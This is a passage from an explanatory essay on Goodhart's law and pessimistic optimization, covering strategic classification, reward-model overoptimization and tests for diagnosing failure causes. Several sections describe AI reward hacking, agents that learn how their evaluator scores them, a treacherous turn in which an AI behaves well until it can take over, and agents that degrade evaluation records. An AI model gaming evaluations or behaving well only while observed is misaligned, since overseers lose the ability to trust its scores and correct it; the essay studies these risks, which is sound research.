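Pessimism makes gaming take more effort. Suppose the gamer starts with a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 4, and that adding a point to the score or removing one from the uncertainty takes one unit of effort. To beat the honest candidate under the greedy rule, the gamer has to raise the score by just over 3 points. Under the pessimistic rule with κ = 1, the gamer's lower bound starts at −1 and has to exceed 5, which takes just over 6 units. Pessimism therefore deters a gamer who is willing to spend 4 units to win, but not one who is willing to spend 10.

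Gaming the evaluator may also take much less effort than this. When all the models in an ensemble share an error, an option that benefits from the error already looks certain, so the agent has no uncertainty to remove.

### Predicting the response

If gaming a rule takes money or effort, the rule's designer can calculate who will do it. This is the idea behind strategic classification, a theory Hardt and colleagues developed for classifying people who respond to the rule. They start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents could respond by buying "an attic full of unread books".

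Their model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant:

1. The Jury learns from labelled examples and publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others.
2. The Contestant sees the rule and may change its features, at a cost that both players know.
3. The Jury scores a point when its decision matches the correct label for the Contestant's original features.

Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so the Contestant will give up anything worth less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

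Suppose a school should admit pupils whose families own more than 150 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02 on this scale. A family will then buy up to 99 books. If the school sets the threshold at 150, nearly every pupil whose family started with more than 50 books gets in. If it sets the threshold at 250, a family with 151 books will buy the 99 it needs, but a family with 150 would need 100 and won't buy them, so the school admits exactly the right pupils.

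The school in effect subtracts 100 from every count to get a lower bound on the original number of books. This penalty depends on how many books a family could have added, not on how unfamiliar the family looks, so a family can't reduce it by seeming ordinary. It does burden honest families, since one with 200 books now has to buy 50 more. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) note in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that other researchers have studied this social burden.

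Hardt and colleagues prove that this approach works for separable costs, where the cost of a change is never negative and depends only on the value of the new state minus the value of the old one. With enough examples, their algorithm comes as close as the designer wants to the best accuracy that any rule could achieve against a gaming Contestant. By their formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to get within 10 percentage points of that accuracy with 95% probability, whatever the correct labels are.

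That optimum may still be poor. If books were free, the number of books would carry no information, and the guarantee would hold only because no rule could use that number. For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the overall best rule as computationally intractable.

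Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can remove a malicious link to avoid detection, but the message then loses its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and its assumptions about how much gaming would hurt them were quite inaccurate.

### When the cost of gaming is uncertain

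In theory, a wrong estimate of the cost can do much more damage than it did in the spam experiment. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that for any two different cost functions of the type it covers, there is a population for which each cost has a perfect rule, but a rule that is perfect under one cost is wrong half the time under the other.

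They construct that population to be as bad as possible, but errors can also be common in more ordinary ones. Suppose the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow bell curves whose means are four standard deviations apart. A designer who predicts the gaming exactly gets 2% of cases wrong. By their formula, the error rate rises to 8% if the designer's estimate of how far people can raise their scores is off by one standard deviation, and to 25% if it is off by two.

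Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that assuming gaming is cheaper than it probably is can also fail, because qualified people have to respond to the rule too. The threshold of 250 books excludes qualified families with between 150 and 210 if families will really buy only 40, and it admits unqualified families with between 90 and 150 if they will buy 160.

Their solution is to put all the plausible costs into an uncertainty set and choose the rule with the lowest worst-case error. Suppose the school knows only that families will buy between 40 and 160 books, and that families are spread evenly over the relevant range. The threshold with the lowest worst-case error is then 250, which at worst misclassifies families across a range of 60 books. A threshold of 310 would keep out every unqualified family, but it could exclude qualified ones with as many as 270 books.

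Pessimism can cover adversarial Goodhart if the uncertainty set describes how agents respond as well as how options score. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's guarantee holds as long as the true cost is in the set, even if that cost changes over time. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) applies the same idea to a set of possible responses around the designer's best guess.

But the designer has to know what kinds of response are possible, such as breeding cobras. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes methods for learning this by deploying a range of rules, recording how people respond to each, and fitting a model of the response. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that this is often impossible or unethical, for example in financial regulation or school testing, where one bad trial can do serious harm.

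### Learning from records of past responses

Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, combine pessimism with a model of how agents respond to a policy, using only past records. A principal, such as a university, announces the policy, and each agent responds according to unrecorded private characteristics, which act as confounders.

The method treats the principal's own past actions as instrumental variables, which influence the quantity of interest but have no connection to the hidden factor. They can therefore reveal a causal effect much as an experiment would. For example, if a university changed its test requirements for reasons unrelated to applicants' private characteristics, the resulting changes in test scores would help show what higher scores are worth. The method then builds a set of models that fit the records and chooses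 the policy whose worst outcome across those models is best.

Yu, Yang and Fan prove an upper limit on the resulting policy's shortfall. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded sequences of decisions, so four times as many records halve it. The records need to cover the best policy reasonably well, but they don't have to cover every policy. The guarantee applies to a pessimist who faces agents that know the policy.

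It requires myopic agents, which maximize only their immediate reward. An agent that plans ahead could behave well while the principal is collecting records. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the extreme example of a treacherous turn, in which a superintelligent AI does what people want until it has enough power to take over, and then pursues its own goal.

In this case, more records make the pessimist more confident. After 1,000 good outcomes in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% lower bound on the rate of good outcomes is about 99.7%. After 100,000 out of 100,000, it is about 99.997%. Both bounds are correct for the conditions of the trials, but neither applies to the agent's behavior once those conditions change.

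### Secret proxies

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret, for instance by not telling employees which metrics their employer uses to evaluate them. Garrabrant thinks this may work against ordinary adversaries but probably not against superintelligent ones. Hardt and colleagues are more sceptical, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project in which the public donated data to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score.

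Secrecy can also hurt the designer. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people must guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. In the book example, suppose the threshold is 250 but families believe it is 240. Qualified families with fewer than 240 books buy just enough to reach 240, and the school rejects them all. The two rules disagree only about households with 240 to 249 books, but the mistake excludes every qualified family that started with fewer than 250.

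Ghalme and colleagues found that this price could be quite large in experiments on a dataset of loan requests. Hiding the rule can do the most harm to people with few social connections, because they have fewer examples to learn from. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which applicants' wrong guesses happened to correct the classifier's mistakes, so the price isn't always positive.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as university applicants look up earlier cut-off scores. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by a number γ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number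 of different profiles that applicants could change into a single profile.

Secrecy also has theoretical support. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* considers an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. An agent who knows how much each task pays can concentrate on the easy one, but a risk-averse agent who doesn't know which will pay more has a reason to work on both. The paper identifies settings in which opaque schemes do better than transparent ones, although they expose the agent to more risk.

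The difference probably depends on what agents do when they are unsure. An employee who responds by working on both tasks does what the employer wants, but a family that responds by buying too few books makes a mistake. Secrecy can help or hurt, so a pessimist can't treat it as a reason to use a smaller penalty.

### Very simple proxies

Garrabrant's other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that no adversary can influence the result. Suppose someone wants to reach Mars as part of a complicated goal. A search for a good overall plan might return one that an adversary designed, which reaches Mars by building a superintelligence that then kills everyone. If the search selects only for speed, that plan might lose to a faster one that doesn't involve the superintelligence.

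Garrabrant stresses that this isn't a good plan and says "it is just all I have". The fastest trip to Mars would probably involve accelerations that no passenger could survive, so extremal Goodhart would defeat the plan.

This suggestion also conflicts with pessimism, which avoids extreme options because their value is uncertain. Garrabrant notes that an adversary can manipulate a few extreme states more easily than all states, which is a reason to prefer the pessimistic approach. Pessimism keeps the optimizer among familiar options, so the adversary would have to influence more of the ordinary ones.

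### Conservative training before further optimization

A system may also be judged by a new evaluator after its cautious training has ended. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested the common assumption that conservative training on fixed data protects a language model from reward hacking in a later stage of training. They report that it made the model more prone to it. No agent in the experiment modelled the evaluator.

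They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded preferences with DPO, at three levels of conservatism. A higher level keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on the average score of three smaller reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems. To measure damage, they divided the average score and the accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amount by which the score exceeded the accuracy over the course of training.

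| Conservatism | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | **145.8** | **2.09** |

Sahoo and colleagues argue that the increase occurs because conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, so later training has fewer ways to improve without exploiting errors in the reward models. Their measurements give this explanation little support. The variety of the models' word choices, measured as entropy, was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, between about 0.81 and 0.82. The most conservative model's entropy rose slightly during later training, and the derivation in their appendix implies that more conservatism should preserve variety.

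The main result is also weak. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The scaled reward was below the scaled accuracy for most of training, and the damage measure excludes those periods. For the least conservative model, the difference between the two fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that its starting accuracy was close to zero and that the scaling is unreliable. The later stage also penalized moving away from the starting model, and this penalty was weighted more heavily at higher levels of conservatism, so the experiment changed two things at once.

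If the result holds up, it is a reason not to assume that caution in one stage of training carries over to a later stage with a different proxy. It isn't evidence against choosing by a lower bound, because the later training maximized the average score. The reward models disagreed most in the run with the most damage, and a penalty for disagreement would have discouraged at least some of the damaging answers.

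## How can one tell which variant is behind a failure?

A designer usually sees only that the score went up while quality went down. The best way to find the cause is to change something, such as where the labels come from, and check whether the failure goes away. The shape of the decline in quality is weaker evidence, although the first attempt to classify reward-model failures relied on it.

### Reading the cause from a curve

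Gao and colleagues tried this in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced people with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

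Let d be the square root of the distance between the optimized language model and the original. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

A higher α makes quality rise faster, and a higher β makes the curve bend down sooner. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after testing up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

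The proxy's score rose roughly in proportion to d. If simple noise were the only problem, the variance-share formula implies that the gold score would also keep rising, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, and attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which they took as a sign of greater robustness.

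They expected causal errors to look like noise. If the proxy rewards length only because informative answers tend to be longer, optimization will partly make answers longer without making them better, and the gold score will rise more slowly than the proxy score. They expected no adversarial errors, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. That expectation was reasonable for the GPT-3 models they used, but the agents that METR investigated in 2026 did try to learn how their evaluation was scored.

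This way of sorting failures has weaknesses. A decline doesn't prove extrapolation, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that heavy-tailed noise alone can make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores. A causal error can also cause a decline if the filler makes answers worse instead of merely longer. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, best-of-N can't produce causal Goodhart because it only selects, and in the padded-answer example, naturally longer answers were better on average.

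The experiment also couldn't detect errors in human judgment, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition.

### Tests that change something

The table shows what should happen to a failure with a single cause.

| Change | Noise | Extrapolation | Causal error | Agent that models the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More labels of the same kind | Shrinks | Mostly remains | Remains | Remains |
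| Labels for the optimized answers | Returns with the next search | Shrinks | Shrinks | May return in a new form |
| Randomly changing one feature within its usual range | Score and quality agree on average | Score and quality agree on average | Score changes, quality doesn't | Depends on the agent's method |
| Picking existing high-scoring cases instead of producing them | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Disappears if the cases predate the rule |
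| Announcing a new scoring rule without retraining | No effect | No effect | No effect | Behavior follows the new rule |

More labels of the same kind are easy to collect, but the result is hard to interpret. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare optimization to picking the best of many independent bell-curve draws with the help of noisy comparisons. They prove that the average gain over an ordinary answer is at most

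σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is how far the language model may move from the original, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and K is large, the limit is 4.17σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.33σ with 600,000. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain also grew roughly with the square root of log M.

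So a designer can't infer that the error is causal if doubling the data barely helps, or that the labels were noisy if it does help. The same growth pattern appeared whether the labels were perfect or about a third of them were flipped. The additional comparisons also came from new prompts, so they widened the reward model's coverage. To test for noisy labels alone, a designer could have people judge the same pairs again.

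Labeling the optimized answers is a better test for extrapolation. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a designer split reinforcement learning into k rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh labels in each. If α and β stay constant, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k, and the loss they attribute to noise doesn't change. The second round adds 0.69 times β · d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

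Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for people, labeled preferences between the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. This roughly matches the formula's prediction. But the best results came from keeping all the earlier data, which gave the reward model being trained four times as many labels by the fourth round. A cleaner test would compare equal numbers of labels for ordinary and optimized answers.

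Fresh labels can also correct a causal error. If the language model has started padding its answers, people's ratings of the padded answers will show that the filler doesn't help. This test therefore can't distinguish causal errors from extrapolation.

A designer can tell a causal error from an extrapolation error by adding one feature to randomly chosen ordinary answers, then checking how the reward model's scores and people's ratings change. If the scores rise and the ratings don't, the reward model has made a causal error on ordinary answers. If the scores and ratings agree on ordinary answers and diverge only on extreme ones, the problem is extrapolation.

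Reber and colleagues' double rewriting measures only a feature's effect on the reward model's score, so people still have to judge the answers. It also assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these add to the score independently of the feature. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. For a language model that has learned to add lists, the relevant effect is that of adding them.

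Perfect edits aren't possible, and Srivastava and colleagues describe their own as approximations. Adding a feature seems easier than removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), AI judges gave direct rewrites about 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature but 8.0 to 8.4 for removing one. The paper's rewriting method raised the removal score to about 9.2 or 9.3.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* raises the more basic objection that even randomized trials don't reveal causal structure unless they cover every combination of features. For example, lists might improve long answers but spoil short ones. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. But to diagnose a particular failure, a designer only needs to test the combinations that the optimizer produces.

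Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, so the most direct test for it is to pick existing cases instead of producing new ones. The designer has to compare picked and produced cases with the same score, since otherwise the produced ones may just be more extreme. The results of Gao and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison, because best-of-N picks among answers while reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, as one would expect from a causal error. But it later peaked at a higher gold score, so causal errors probably weren't the main problem.

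To test whether an agent is modeling the evaluator, the designer can change the scoring rule and let the system find out about the change without retraining it. Retraining would make the test less informative, because the system's behavior would then probably follow the new rule whatever caused the failure.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a way to measure the response. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the weight it gives each one is

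λ · (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) · (weight for the designer)

They estimate λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. Suppose λ = 0.6, and the designer gives accuracy and formatting a weight of 1 each. If the evaluation gives formatting a weight of 2 and ignores accuracy, the agent's weights are 1.6 for formatting and 0.4 for accuracy. If the evaluation then swaps its two weights, the agent's effort should shift to accuracy.

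A λ above zero doesn't prove deliberate gaming, because the model requires only that the agent behave as if it maximized this weighted sum. An agent that games deliberately may also have a λ near zero, because if it always suspects a test, it may behave the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating it.

When several agents face the same rule, a designer can look for gaming by comparing them. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) estimates how the rate of a decision would change if one agent replaced another, and ranks the agents accordingly. This comparison won't reveal gaming if every agent games the rule equally.

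All of these tests need a measure of quality that doesn't share the proxy's flaws. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a diagnostic score meant to detect a legal reasoning model's reliance on surface features. Before training, the score varied from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards it was near 0.99 for almost every answer, and almost all the answers were wrong. The score depended mostly on length, the feature that training had increased most.

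### Why did the assistant write so many lists?

Eisenstein and colleagues found that their trained assistant used more lists in its answers, and there are at least two plausible explanations. The failure could be extremal if lists suit the questions for which people usually write them, and the reward models wrongly extended this pattern to other questions. It could be causal if careful writers tend to use lists, and the reward models scored answers higher for the lists instead of the care. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both variants, so the ambiguity isn't limited to lists.

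Noise in individual reward models is an unlikely explanation, because the models in the ensemble shared the error. Deliberate gaming is also unlikely, since this was a 2023 experiment with small models. Fresh labels for the assistant's answers would probably reduce the number of lists whichever of the two remaining explanations is correct.

The designer could learn more by randomly adding lists to answers, testing questions where lists are common separately from questions where they are rare. The extremal explanation is right if lists improve answers only where they are common, and the causal explanation is right if lists don't help even there.

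The editing experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues slightly supports the extremal explanation. People, like the reward models, usually preferred the version with a list, so lists seem to make ordinary answers more attractive. But that experiment used different reward models, and the people who labelled Eisenstein and colleagues' data had not favoured lists.

A pessimistic penalty for unfamiliar answers could work against an extremal error, provided that it takes into account the question and not just the format. It might do little against a causal error, because the penalty could be close to zero for the questions where lists are common.

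### Objections to the four variants

The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law. Height remains a useful measure when a basketball coach selects for it, because seven-footers are still better on average than players a foot shorter. The coach misses the best player only because height was never a perfect measure. The essay suggests reserving the name for losses beyond this unavoidable error. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. Dropping the regressional variant would shorten the list of Goodhart failures that pessimism can address, but it wouldn't change how pessimism handles noise.

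The distinction between noise and extrapolation is easier to defend. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates it to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them. It also says that extremal failures can involve a sharp change with little warning. A smooth curve like Gao and colleagues' may therefore not predict what happens beyond the measured range.

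The essay also objects that adversarial Goodhart is very broad, and that its definition refers to agents while the definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical. The author has mostly come to accept the mixed definitions but would still like to divide the category further. In one of the essay's examples, a program was learning to navigate a room. Penalties were common and rewards were hard to earn, but leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the program learned to leave. A lower bound on the reward wouldn't have helped, because the program's estimate of its reward was accurate.

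Wang and Huang suggest a different division. They conjecture that agents above some level of capability move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation system. An agent that degrades the system might corrupt the records a pessimist uses to calculate its lower bound.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. In a reply to the essay, Manheim writes that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination. A designer should therefore ask whether an agent caused a failure and, if so, how, because pessimism may stop an agent that pushes toward unfamiliar extremes but not one that exploits a causal error the data seem to support.

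### Other ways to sort failures

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts failures by what the optimizer gets wrong about cause and effect:

- **Structure** is which variables affect which. Researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but if the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help.
- **Function** is how strongly and in what form one variable affects another. Biologists once expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, and Max Kleiber found a power of 3/4. The two predictions differ by 6% for an animal twice as heavy, but by a factor of three for one that is a million times heavier.
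- **Randomness** is how the unexplained variation behaves. A planner who underestimates how often extreme accidents occur will prepare badly for the worst ones.

Failures also differ in when the mistake arises. The optimizer's model may be wrong from the start, become outdated, or be correct until the optimizer's own action makes it wrong, as with the company whose windmills slow the wind.

In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, extremal Goodhart is an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart is a change in the environment between learning and acting. Mateusz describes regressional Goodhart as an intervention that raises the measure partly by a route that bypasses the goal, rather than as an error about randomness. This fits poorly with Manheim and Garrabrant's version, which needs no intervention.

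The scheme is useful for pessimism because it shows what has to vary within the uncertainty set. The farmer's set contained straight lines with different slopes, so it covered errors about the slope but not about the shape of the curve. The set has to include other causal diagrams to cover errors of structure, and ways the world or other agents might respond to cover later changes. The results about the four variants still hold, but the scheme explains why pessimism can succeed in one case of a variant and fail in another.

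Majka and El-Mhamdi classify failures by their outcome as optimization gets stronger:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | What happens to the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum | Stays correlated with the goal |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum | Correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

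A designer can learn from this how much is at stake, but not whether a lower bound would help. Noise alone can lead to a benign or a strong outcome, and applying the same penalty to every option changes neither outcome.

Besides ordinary confounding, Majka and colleagues describe "mirror confounding" and a cascading structure. A pessimistic optimizer whose uncertainty set allows only for ordinary confounders could miss both.
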